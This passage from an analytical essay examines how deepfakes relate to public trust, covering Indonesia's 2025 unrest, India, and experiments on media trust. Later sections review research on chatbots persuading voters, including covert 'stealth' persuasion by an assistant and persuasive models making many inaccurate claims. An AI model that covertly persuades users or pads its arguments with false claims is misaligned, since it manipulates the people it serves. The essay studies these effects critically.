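Idris says that deepfakes and misinformation fuelled the protests, and Marbun calls the clip a weapon that mobilised the public. These are the strongest published claims linking the clip to the unrest. Neither researcher has evidence about the people who broke into the house.

News reports at the time mostly gave other reasons for the looting. AFP's *Indonesian finance minister's home looted as protest anger grows* (2025) connects it to Affan Kurniawan's death and anger over lawmakers' perks. APSN (2025), a site that reposts Indonesian news, reports that one disputed benefit was worth nearly ten times the average basic monthly salary in Jakarta. Tempo's editorial *Problems remaining after the looting of Sri Mulyani's residence* (2025) blames layoffs, falling purchasing power and bad budgeting. Asia News Network's *Angry mobs ransack, loot Indonesian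 officials' homes as unrest escalates* also mentions the clip, along with the backlash against Sri Mulyani's genuine words.

Crowds also looted four lawmakers' homes that weekend, and doctored clips can't explain most of those attacks. Ahmad Sahroni was known for his luxury cars. Eko Patrio and Uya Kuya had danced during parliament's annual session, in videos that were real, and people shared their addresses online after the attack on Sahroni's house, according to APSN. Uya was also the victim of a cheapfake, an old clip of him dancing with a false caption implying that he thought three million rupiah a day was a small sum. Since politicians with no known fake about them had their homes looted too, a finance minister who had just questioned teachers' pay might well have been a target anyway.

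The timing supports the same conclusion. Idris's team analysed 13,780 posts on X from the protests and found that anger peaked from 28 to 30 August, around the driver's death, when the clip was about two weeks old and the denial more than a week old. The analysis covers only the protest period, so it can't show how much anger the clip had caused earlier. There may also have been some planning, as a witness in Republika's *Eyewitness Horror Story* (2025) described looters with knives and drones.

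The clip probably made Sri Mulyani more hated and may have helped make her house a target, but it is very unlikely to have caused the unrest. Police made arrests, and information about what the arrested people had watched and believed would be much better evidence of the clip's effect than anything published so far.

A year later, officials were worried about deepfakes before any had been identified. OECD's *Indonesian Official Warns of AI-Driven Deepfake Misinformation Ahead of August Demonstrations* (2026) records a warning by Aris Marsudiyanto, who heads a government agency, that deepfakes might incite unrest at planned protests. The warning was reasonable after what had happened to Sri Mulyani, but it could also make it easier for officials to dismiss genuine footage, including footage of the police, which is often the most important at a protest.

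### What differed besides trust

Trust can't explain much of the difference between these two countries, and other differences are easier to connect to what happened. In 2024, trust in news was 41% in India and 35% in Indonesia. The Indian figure covers mostly English-speaking internet users, so it would exclude most of the villagers in Garimella's studies.

Language also affects how deepfakes spread in the two countries. Most Indonesians understand Indonesian, so one clip of a minister can anger teachers across the country within days. Indian parties have to reach voters in dozens of languages, which gives them a practical reason to use AI openly for translation. A fake in Hindi has to be remade in Tamil before it can have much effect in Tamil Nadu. The fake Prabowo speech was in Arabic for a different reason. Most voters would not have understood it, but they would have recognised the language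 of the Quran.

WhatsApp reaches roughly a third of the population in both countries, with more than 500 million users in India and about 100 million in Indonesia, according to Garimella and colleagues. In Indonesia, 56% of people in the Reuters Institute's online survey used it for news in 2026, up 13 points in a year. Some defences are impossible on the app in both countries. Badrinathan told the Center for the Advanced Study of India that a platform can't attach a warning to a message it can't read.

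The countries differ more in who uses the groups. In the Jharkhand village, caste and Hindu nationalist groups were 13% of the groups but supplied 40% of the viral messages. The Indonesian students had no explicitly political groups, and none of their viral messages supported the outgoing president or his family. A false story that helps India's governing party can therefore reach voters through existing groups, while the clip of Sri Mulyani, which hurt Indonesia's government, spread mainly because people were angry. If this pattern holds generally, Indians are most exposed to fakes from people in power, and Indonesians to fakes about people in power. Distrust of the government would then protect Indians but make Indonesians easier to fool.

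Pressure on journalists affects who is left to correct a fake. The Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* describes how the Indian government ordered X to block posts and accounts in early 2024, under threat of penalties that included imprisonment. Television can also make false stories look more credible. Garimella and colleagues found that clips of pro-BJP news programmes had this effect when they circulated in the same groups as the stories, so a villager who trusted television would have been easier to mislead.

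In Indonesia, 549 journalists lost their jobs in 2025, according to the country's Alliance of Independent Journalists, and large layoffs were reported at Kompas TV and CNN Indonesia. Both were among the news brands that carried the correction of the Sri Mulyani clip, as was Tempo, which President Prabowo had attacked as "foreign-funded media" early that year. Sri Mulyani, his finance minister, then needed Tempo's readers to believe its report that the clip was a hoax.

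## Whether deepfakes lower trust in turn

Trust may affect how people react to deepfakes, but deepfakes may also lower trust. Trust in news in Slovakia has fallen from 27% in the year of the fake Šimečka recording to 19% now. If that recording and later fakes caused part of the fall, a researcher who finds many deceived people in Slovakia today may mistake damage from earlier fakes for an effect of low trust.

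The same doubt applies to the finding by Chan and colleagues that people in higher-trust countries report seeing less misinformation. Trust may keep people away from misinformation, or misinformation may lower a country's trust. If deepfakes do lower trust, a country that starts with a good, trusted broadcaster can gradually lose that defence. Otherwise, removing every deepfake from the internet would do nothing to restore trust.

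A deepfake could lower trust by making an institution look bad to people who believe the fake, as a fake picture of a collapsed bridge might do to a government. It could also lower trust by making people doubt everything else they see, which can happen even if they recognise the fake. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

### The Obama video

Political communication researchers Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick ran the first experiment in 2020 and summarise it in Good Authority's *Deepfakes are here. These deceptive videos erode trust in all news media*. They used a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which an AI-made Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. Halfway through, the screen splits to show the actor Jordan Peele doing the voice.

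Each of 2,005 British participants saw one of three cuts. Vaccari and Chadwick then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump the offensive word.

| Cut of the video | Yes (deceived) | Don't know | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds, only the insult | 14.9% | 35.1% | 50.0% |
| 26 seconds, no reveal | 16.4% | 36.9% | 46.7% |
| Full video, with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% | 55.6% |

The two cuts without the reveal deceived no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure. (It may seem odd that 17% answered yes after watching the reveal. The question asked whether Obama had "ever" used the word, so some people may have been guessing about his private conversations.)

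Vaccari and Chadwick also asked people, before and after the video, how far they trusted news on social media. Those who were unsure about the insult trusted this news less afterwards, by about 0.175 on a four-point scale, after allowing for their earlier answers. Later researchers usually cite this result.

The deceptive cuts, which left out the reveal, made only about 8.5 more people in 100 unsure, so the drop in trust they caused through uncertainty was small, at 0.085 × 0.175, or about 0.015 of a step. They had no other detectable effect on trust. On average, people who saw them trusted social media news almost exactly as much as people who saw the reveal.

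The researchers could randomize which video people saw, but not whether they felt uncertain afterward. Someone who was already losing faith in the internet might both answer "don't know" and report less trust. The study also had no group that saw no video, so the deepfake may have left trust unchanged while the reveal raised it slightly.

Vaccari and Chadwick nevertheless warn of "a damaging attitudinal spiral" in which fakes make people uncertain, uncertainty makes them distrustful, and distrust makes them cynical. Cynical people would then take less care over what they share, so more fakes would circulate. The experiment provides evidence only about uncertainty and distrust. Vaccari and Chadwick also concede that falling trust may be a rational response to years of online disinformation scandals. Seeing a deepfake on Facebook is arguably a good reason to trust news there a bit less.

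### A collapsed bridge in Detroit and in Singapore

Saifuddin Ahmed's team recruited 303 Americans and 310 Singaporeans in June 2023 for *False failures, real distrust*. Some saw a social media post with an AI-made picture of a collapsed bridge, supposedly in Detroit for the Americans and in the west of Singapore for the Singaporeans. The others saw no post. Everyone then rated the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing" from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning more distrust.

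| | Saw the fake | Saw nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.48 | 3.19 | +0.29 |
| Singapore | 2.46 | 2.51 | −0.05 |

The fake raised distrust among Americans by 0.24 standard deviations, a small increase, and had no detectable effect in Singapore, where people already trusted their government more. If this holds generally, each new fake would slightly lower trust in government where it is already low and leave it unchanged where it is high, widening the gap between countries.

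But the evidence for a difference between the countries is weaker than the evidence for an effect in the United States. The two differences in the table are 0.34 apart, and by a rough calculation chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. Ahmed's team also give explanations other than trust. Singapore's infrastructure rarely fails, and the country is small, so people there may have known that the bridge was standing. They advise caution in comparing the countries because the pictures were different. Nobody checked how realistic participants found either picture, so the Detroit one may have been more convincing.

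The design also can't show whether the fake affected trusting people less than distrustful people, because the researchers measured trust only at the end. Among Americans who saw the fake, more educated people distrusted the government less. There was no such link among Americans who saw nothing, though the evidence for this difference is borderline.

Fakes can also damage the reputation of an institution's leader. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler showed 802 Austrians a real, mislabelled, crudely edited or deepfaked video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. People found the deepfake hard to believe, but it still lowered their opinion of her integrity. It is unknown whether this also lowers trust in the Commission.

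### Finding out that a clip was fake

The Americans who believed the picture of the broken bridge was real had no reason to think less of the media until somebody told them it was fake.

In *After Deception*, Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) tested how discovering a deepfake affects the credibility people give audio-visual media. Each of the 951 German participants received a genuine or deepfake news item as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. After participants answered questions about the item, the researchers told those who had received a deepfake that it was one. These people then rated audio-visual media as less credible, whichever format they had received. People who had received a genuine item did not change their ratings.

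People lose trust in the media over a deepfake only if they learn that it was fake. Fast fact-checkers may therefore protect people's beliefs but lower their trust. Whether that loss of trust is bad depends on whether people become sceptics or cynics, and a lower average trust rating is consistent with both.

Weikmann and colleagues also asked people how well they thought they could tell real media from fake. This confidence fell among all participants, including those who had seen only genuine material. Reporterzy.info's *Deepfake Blurs Truth and Falsehood* describes two experiments with 1,826 people by Qiang Liu, Lin Wang and Mengyu Luo in Shanghai. As Mohamed summarises their results, people with little confidence in their own ability to deal with AI were more cynical. Together, the two studies suggest that deepfakes could make people doubt their own abilities and then become cynical,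 but neither study followed the same people through both steps.

In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust*, Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian (2024) had 2,735 Americans in two experiments rate the accuracy of headlines, and varied how many of the headlines were false. People who saw a higher share of false headlines came to trust the news less, but they also became overconfident, whereas the Germans lost confidence, perhaps because somebody had just shown them their mistake. The experiments exposed people to far more false news than most of them would see in an ordinary week, so they show that fakes can lower trust if there are enough of them, but not that there are enough in everyday life.

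### What readers of a German newspaper did

These results all measure what people say. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) could also observe what people did, because they ran their experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper.

Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, 17,199 people, nearly all of them subscribers, took a short quiz with three pairs of pictures. About half had to say which pictures AI had made, and they got 28% of the answers right. The others saw similar pictures, all genuine, and got 88% right when asked to name the countries the pictures came from.

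According to figures Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026, the AI quiz made people considerably more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered trust in all six outlets they asked about, from the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* itself to TikTok, by about 0.05 standard deviations for a typical outlet and nearly 0.1 for the six combined. On a scale from 0 to 3, trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell from 2.91 to about 2.89, and trust in Instagram from 0.76 to about 0.71.

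Yet among the roughly 6,000 people whose browsing the researchers could follow, those who took the AI quiz visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days, or about one extra visit per reader every nine days. After the fifth day, the researchers could no longer tell the difference from chance. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Five months later, about 3% of the AI group had cancelled, compared with about 4% of the others, so the quiz prevented roughly a third of cancellations.

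This is the best evidence that fakes can send people towards reliable sources, but it comes from people who already read the newspaper. Heavy readers, the quarter of the group who averaged 11 visits a day, made about three quarters of the extra visits. Light readers, who visited about once every three days, did not change their habits. Nearly everyone who took the quiz rated their trust in the newspaper near the top of the scale, and nobody has run the same study with people who think the newspaper lies.

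The drop in trust may also have been short-lived. When Campante and colleagues surveyed a different, smaller sample of 1,683 people in February 2026, they found no effect on concern or trust. The 2025 effect on concern was large enough that even this smaller survey should have detected it, so that effect had probably disappeared. Perhaps people forget a quiz, or perhaps by 2026 people already knew that AI pictures were hard to spot and learned nothing new from it.

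The newspaper has since run a bigger trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). In September and October 2025, the researchers divided about 150,000 subscribers into three groups and sent one an article on spotting deepfake videos, another an ordinary story, and the third nothing. They have not posted results yet. The registered outcomes are browsing and subscribing, so we may not learn about trust from the trial. Like the earlier trial, it includes only subscribers.

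### Americans who thought they had seen AI in the campaign

The link between deepfakes and lower trust looks stronger in surveys than in experiments. In *Synthetic Campaign Communication and Election Confidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Christoffersen, working with Julien Labarre, analysed two surveys of 1,003 and 1,059 American adults, conducted during and after the 2024 presidential election. In both surveys, people who reported more frequently seeing campaign material they suspected was synthetic had less confidence in the election results.

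These surveys can't show that deepfakes lowered people's confidence in the election result, because they asked each group at only one point in time. The distrust may have come first. Someone who already believes that officials rig elections has reason to suspect that the videos in his feed are fake, so he may report seeing more deepfakes than a neighbour who saw the same feed. A third factor, such as spending hours a day on partisan accounts, could also cause both the suspicion of videos and the doubt about the result.

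The survey question measures what people suspect, so it misses any fakes they believed. The surveys are therefore, if anything, a better guide to the effects of doubt than of deception. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to ask the same people about elections before and after exposure to deepfakes, and record what appeared on their screens.

*Misinformation in action* (Ognyanova and colleagues, 2020) examined trust and exposure to fake news in general, not deepfakes specifically. The researchers surveyed people repeatedly around the 2018 American midterm elections, and 227 of them, about 8%, agreed to have their browsing recorded, according to Rutgers' *"Fake News" Lowers Trust in Mainstream Media Across Party Lines, Study Finds*. Exposure to fake news was associated with lower trust in mainstream media among supporters of both parties, but with higher trust in government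 among moderates and conservatives. The paper's title attributes the higher trust in government to the party in power, which was the Republicans at the time.

This still isn't an experiment, and people choose the sites they visit. In the Swedish panel by Andersen and colleagues, distrust and alternative news use reinforced each other. But it is a reminder that a fake can raise trust in one institution while lowering trust in another. The Hungarian government presumably hoped its AI videos would do this.

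### A spiral or a flight to trusted outlets

The same readers could show both Vaccari and Chadwick's spiral and the German newspaper's extra visits if they lose trust in every source and turn to the one in which their trust has fallen least. Campante and colleagues build a model on this idea, in which people want accurate information and use an outlet less when they expect more error from it.

As a simplified example, suppose a reader divides her attention between a newspaper and a social media feed in proportion to their reliability, defined as one divided by the error (strictly, the variance) she expects from each. She expects an error of 1 from the newspaper and 4 from the feed, so the newspaper gets 80% of her attention. AI fakes then add 4 to the error she expects from the feed. The newspaper's new share of her attention depends on how many of the fakes she thinks it keeps out.

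| What she thinks the newspaper keeps out | Error she expects from the newspaper | Error she expects from the feed | Newspaper's share of her attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fakes | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 90% of the fakes | 1.4 | 8 | 85% |
| 75% of the fakes | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| None of them | 5 | 8 | 62% |

In every row she trusts the newspaper less than before. She uses it more only if the fraction of fakes it lets through is below the ratio of its old error to the feed's, which is one quarter here. A good newspaper that readers think can't filter out fakes loses the most, because it started with the biggest lead.

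The effect on trust should therefore depend heavily on where readers think fakes come from. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports that most American coverage of misinformation blames social media. In its two experiments, people who read such coverage trusted news on social media less and print news more. The Irish figures look similar. After the forged RTÉ bulletin, trust in RTÉ held steady while trust in news in general fell.

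Warnings don't always help the press in this way. Lubag (2024), in *Study shows how efforts to combat misinformation might undermine trust*, describes research in which warnings and fact-checks made accurate news seem less credible. A general warning that anything might be false probably doesn't steer people toward better sources, as a warning about a particular source of fakes does.

People can turn to trusted outlets after a deepfake only if there are outlets they trust. Hungarians had RTL and HVG in 2026, despite their low trust in news in general. In Slovakia, a majority trusted only one news brand in 15, so people who learn that a recording was fake have fewer outlets to turn to. People within one country can be expected to differ for the same reason. Loyal readers of a good newspaper may read it more after each deepfake, while people who distrust every outlet may turn further away from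 the news. A national average would hide both changes.

A spiral of falling trust could affect a whole country only if the small losses also added up. If trust in news follows a bell curve, Slovakia's fall from 27% to 19% is a shift of about 0.27 standard deviations, three to five times the drop that the German quiz caused. A few shocks like the quiz could in principle produce that fall if each reached nearly everyone and none wore off. But the best-known Slovak recording had perhaps 130,000 views, and the German effect seems to have worn off within a year. The takeover of the public broadcaster and the hundreds of advertisements attacking journalists are likelier causes. No experiment has come close to testing the effect of a new fake every week.

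The spiral seems most likely where the outlets people would turn to for reliable news also spread fakes. In March 2024, according to Mohamed, a member of the Sudanese public used AI to make a fake recording of Hemedti plotting with civilian politicians. People had already identified it as AI-made when others shared it as authentic. National television helped spread it, so a viewer who left social media for the national broadcaster would have met the same fake there. The country's ruling council has also posted an AI-generated video on its official accounts.

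## Whether trust protects against persuasion by AI systems

A viewer who no longer trusts social media or the national broadcaster may ask a chatbot instead. Suppose the imaginary voter asks one about the interior minister, and somebody has set it up to win votes for his rivals. The chatbot can describe his record and answer her doubts for as long as she keeps talking to it, without using a fake recording of him.

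A broadcaster can often settle an argument about a deepfake by showing that the recording is false. A chatbot may make twenty claims, most of them true, so there is no single falsehood to expose. Unlike a recording, it can also adapt its case to what users say. Users choose to ask a chatbot, whereas deepfakes usually reach people through somebody else's post. The conversations are also private, so election officials will not spot the persuasion within minutes, as Irish officials spotted the fake RTÉ bulletin. If trust protects users here, it must do so by making them doubt the chatbot or by giving them somebody reliable to check its claims with.

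### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, ran the largest experiments on persuasion by AI systems. They had 76,977 British participants between December 2024 and May 2025, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and rated the statements again. The models were told to argue for a position on one of 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

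A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

Tailoring an AI's message to each person, which many people fear, made it only about 0.4 points more persuasive. Model size mattered more, adding about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used in training. The further training that developers do after this initial stage mattered more still, and two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points.

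Much of the persuasion came from facts, or from claims that looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on information moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than information. Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

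The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on information, compared with 78% otherwise. The table compares the average conversation with those the researchers predicted, using a statistical model, would be the most persuasive. The last row multiplies the two rows above it.

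| | Average conversation | Most persuasive conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in points | 9.4 | 15.9 |
| Change among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 | 26.1 |
| Checkable claims | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |
| Inaccurate claims per conversation | About 1 | About 7 |

The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A model that makes more claims seems to get more of them wrong.

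This weakens the hope that trusted sources will protect people. If the most persuasive conversations also lasted nine minutes, the listener heard a new claim about every 24 seconds. Even someone who fully trusts her newspaper is unlikely to look up 22 claims to find the seven that are wrong.

### Voters in three countries

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned voters to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. Voters placed themselves between the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the difference between the two groups' final positions, adjusted for their initial positions.

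| Country | Participants | Gap between the two groups | Gap when the chatbot avoided facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,306 | 2.9 points | Not tested |
| Canada | 1,530 | 10.0 points | 4.2 points |
| Poland | 2,118 | 9.9 points | 2.2 points |

The two chatbots pushed in opposite directions, so each moved people by roughly half the gap. Even so, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* reports larger effects than researchers usually find for video adverts. The results also agree with the British ones on the importance of facts, since chatbots that could not use facts lost most of their persuasive effect.

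Americans changed their views the least, more likely because they had already made up their minds about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris than because they trust their media very little. The Americans' earlier preferences and the chatbot's side together accounted for 94% of the variation in their final answers, compared with roughly 80% in Canada and Poland. In a smaller experiment by the same researchers, on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, 193 people had no strong views. Among them, those the chatbot urged to vote yes ended up 23 points more favourable than those it urged to vote no. People seem to change their views most on subjects they have thought about least, whatever country they live in.

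Lin and colleagues report that chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. If users of right-wing alternative media elsewhere distrust mainstream outlets as widely as those in Denmark do, some of the people who hear the least accurate arguments may also be the least willing to accept a newspaper's correction.

### Persuasion outside a survey

The people in these three elections knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. Two experiments from 2026 address that doubt, but their results conflict.

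*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on people's actions, including whether they sign a petition, as well as on their opinions. So the changes go beyond polite survey answers. But participants talked to the AI because researchers had asked them to.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a study of an AI assistant with 3,160 participants. Over eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued to 1,422 of them for one side on universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. Their views hardly changed. Of all the experiments, this one is the closest to ordinary use, but it covered only one issue, and the researchers never carried out a planned second follow-up survey.

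The difference probably comes from how much people talked about politics. A survey makes people discuss a political question for several minutes, while people using an assistant at home mostly want help with other things. Hackenburg and colleagues had already warned that people may not choose to keep up demanding political conversations. The imaginary voter chose to ask about the minister and wants to know the answer, so she is more like the people in the survey experiments than the assistant's users. But for most people on most days, the eight-week study is likely to be the better guide.

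### AI-written text compared with AI-made images

Most earlier research on AI-written falsehoods tested text that people simply read. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, reviewed that research in 2026. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*, the review combined 60 effect estimates from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. People in more recent studies found AI-written misinformation more accurate and credible than people in older studies did, but they were more sceptical of false images, including deepfakes.

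Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, conclude in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (2026) that text is the more immediate and persuasive risk. They think the review may understate this risk because most of the trials used fixed passages, and chatbots seem to be more persuasive.

The conclusion about text is plausible, but the comparison with images is weaker than it looks. The review measures whether people find something credible, and a deepfake can do harm without being credible, as the fake speeches by Pelosi and Buma did. Lower credibility could reflect a response bias. Many people also still believe fake videos. In March 2026 Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared an AI-made clip of missiles hitting Tel Aviv.

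The review provides little evidence on whether trust protects people, because its trials come overwhelmingly from the United States and Western Europe. It doesn't show whether AI-written text is more persuasive in Slovakia or Indonesia.

### What distrust might do to a conversation

The imaginary voter's distrust might protect her against persuasion by AI. If she thinks that everyone powerful lies, she may distrust the companies that make chatbots as well as the government and the broadcaster. She would then distrust AI too and find its arguments less convincing.

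Distrust of institutions might make people easier for AI systems to persuade. A chatbot doesn't belong to a political party, has no editor for a minister to pressure, and answers politely at any hour. Someone who has stopped believing the institutions around her might see it as the only neutral source left and rely on it instead.

The obvious test is to compare how far a chatbot moves trusting and distrustful people, but none of these experiments seems to report that comparison for trust in government or the news media. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted AI and gave the answer to some of the models as one of nine facts about the person. Trust in institutions was not among the nine, and neither the paper nor the list of analyses in its supplement breaks down the results by trust. Lin and colleagues looked for differences across 19 characteristics in Canada and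 18 in Poland, including belief in God and trust in AI, but not trust in the government, the courts or the press.

Without a direct test, we can ask whether people who distrust institutions also tend to distrust AI, and whether distrust of AI makes its arguments less persuasive.

### Whether distrust of institutions spreads to AI

Some evidence suggests that trust protects against persuasion by AI systems. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in AI systems. Only about a tenth of the studies compared countries.

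In *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, Huang, Jia and Pan (2026) surveyed 405 people in China who used both Chinese and foreign chatbots. The table shows how respondents rated the competence and reliability of the Chinese model DeepSeek and the American ChatGPT, on a scale from 1 to 5. Low and high institutional trust mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Trust in institutions | Trust in DeepSeek | Trust in ChatGPT |
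|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 |

The low-trust group trusted ChatGPT less than the high-trust group did, though the reverse should have been true if distrustful people turned to foreign AI as a neutral alternative. The low-trust group also rated the two models almost the same, so there is no sign that they preferred the one their own government doesn't regulate.

The high-trust group placed extra trust in the domestic model, especially emotional trust, such as a willingness to share feelings with it. This could be dangerous where a trusted government influences what a chatbot tells people about politics, just as trust in a captured broadcaster can be.

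The sample was small, young and mostly students, and it excluded people who refuse to use chatbots. More importantly, the questions about institutions mostly concerned how the government handles AI, and people who think officials govern AI well would likely trust AI somewhat more.

Comparing countries gives a different answer. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares Denmark with Romania. Its figures for trust in AI come from a cross-national study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which surveyed about 1,000 people online in each country between November 2024 and January 2025.

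| | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| Tend to trust the national parliament, spring 2026 | 67% | 25% |
| Tend to trust the legal system, spring 2026 | 90% | 45% |
| Trust in AI systems, out of 7 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Think current laws and safeguards for AI are adequate | 36% | 47% |
| Used generative AI in the past three months, 2025 | 48% | 18% |

Romanians trust their institutions far less than Danes do, but they trust AI as much or slightly more. If distrust of institutions simply carried over to AI, Romanians would trust AI much less than Danes do. Their slightly higher trust in AI may come from the sample, though, since 56% of the Romanian respondents had a degree, compared with 45% of the Danish ones.

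The KPMG–Melbourne data for all countries combined may explain why the Chinese and European results differ. Confidence in the companies that develop AI and the rules that govern it was the best predictor of trust in AI, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for perceived benefits and 0.11 for knowledge and training. People may therefore judge AI by how well they think it is controlled rather than by their trust in parliament. Danes trust their parliament but doubt the safeguards on AI. The Chinese survey covered something close to those safeguards, which probably explains the link found there.

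A comparison of two countries can't establish much. It would look the same even if, within Romania, the people who distrust parliament most also distrust AI most.

### Whether distrust of AI blunts its arguments

The best evidence that trust affects persuasion by AI comes from Canada, where Lin and colleagues found that trust in AI mattered more than any other characteristic, and that chatbots persuaded people more if they trusted AI more. In Poland, age mattered most, and older people were persuaded less. These analyses were exploratory and done after the results were in, so another Canadian sample might give a different ranking. People who trust AI may also be easier to persuade in general.

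Experiments that change how people see the chatbot are better at isolating the effect of trust. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot that challenged people's mistaken beliefs about economics persuaded them less when they saw it as politically biased. This suggests that looking neutral helps a chatbot persuade, which supports part of the idea that AI fills a gap. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a short warning before the conversation also reduced persuasion.

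But general suspicion of AI does little to protect people from persuasion. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments, with 1,223 people in total, on a misleading article written by AI. The article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to AI. Warning people in advance lowered their trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found a similar result for labels in a survey experiment on 1,601 Americans.

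One explanation is that people discount an argument more when they learn its purpose than when they learn only that AI wrote it. AI can write both honest and misleading text, so the label alone gives readers little reason to doubt the content. The format may also explain the difference, since the warnings that worked came before conversations and those that failed concerned fixed text. Either way, a warning is not a complete defence, because voters in the American, Canadian and Polish experiments knew the chatbot's purpose and still shifted their views.

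Trust and persuasion can even go in opposite directions. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave chatbots a party identity. Users became less polarised when a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them or one from the opposing party agreed. But afterwards they trusted AI less than people who had talked to an agreeable chatbot from their own party.

Distrust of institutions would probably give little protection against persuasion by AI, even if institutional trust is linked to trust in AI and trust in AI is linked to persuasion. In the Chinese survey, the correlation between trust in institutions and trust in a chatbot's competence was 0.28. Suppose, for illustration, that trust in AI has a correlation of 0.2 with how far a conversation moves someone. If institutional trust matters only through trust in AI, its own correlation with persuasion is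 roughly 0.28 × 0.2, or about 0.06. Researchers would need around 2,500 people in persuasive conversations to have a good chance of detecting a correlation that small, more than Lin and colleagues had in any of the three countries. The effect may therefore be too small to matter much to any one voter, and the existing election experiments could have missed it even if they had measured institutional trust.

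### Whether distrustful people turn to chatbots

Distrust could still matter by changing who asks a chatbot about politics. If people who have given up on the news go to chatbots instead, they will hear more of these arguments, even if each argument is no more persuasive to them than to anyone else.

The 2026 Digital News Report gives limited support for the idea that trust protects against persuasion by AI systems. About one person in five trusted chatbots' answers, and 37% trusted most news. Even if everyone who trusted chatbots was among the 63% who did not say they trusted the news, more than two-thirds of that group did not say they trusted chatbots either.

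In India, 22% of the sample use chatbots for news, more than twice the global share. Distrust is unlikely to be the reason, because trust in news there is slightly above the average. A more likely reason is that the sample is young, since young people in most countries try new technology early.

Denmark and Romania don't fit well with the idea that people turn to AI to fill a gap left by their institutions. Romanians have far more reason to look for an alternative, yet Danes are nearly three times as likely to have used generative AI. Much of the difference comes from work and education, but Danes are also more likely to use it for private purposes (35% against 15%). Lucau and colleagues think digital skills and opportunities at work or in education explain the difference better than trust does. Romanian use is also concentrated among the young and educated, and is close to zero among people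 aged 55 to 74 with little education.

These figures cover every use of generative AI, so they can't show who asks about politics. The KPMG–Melbourne study, which covered AI more broadly, even found higher regular use in Romania, at 62% compared with 57%, though its online panel over-represents educated city-dwellers.

The Reuters Institute asks the same respondents whether they trust the news and whether they use chatbots to get it. Comparing each person's two answers, within each of the 48 markets and age group by age group, would show whether people who distrust the news use chatbots for it more. This would cost almost nothing because the interviews are already done.

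## Which defences depend on trust

An election authority that expects a deepfake could pay fact-checkers, ask platforms to label AI-made clips, warn voters in advance, or open a phone line for suspicious recordings. Each defence depends on voters trusting something different, so one that succeeds in Finland may fail in Slovakia.

| Defence | What people have to trust | Evidence where trust is low |
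|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks and official denials | The person or outlet making the correction | Experiments in Poland and the United States |
| Advance warnings and literacy training | Their own judgement | Experiments in Poland and the United States |
| Labels and provenance marks (records attached to a file showing its origin) | Whoever issues the label or mark | Apparently none for provenance marks |
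| Tiplines and local messengers | Somebody or something close to them | A working tipline in India, but no measure of its effect on belief |

### Fact-checks and denials

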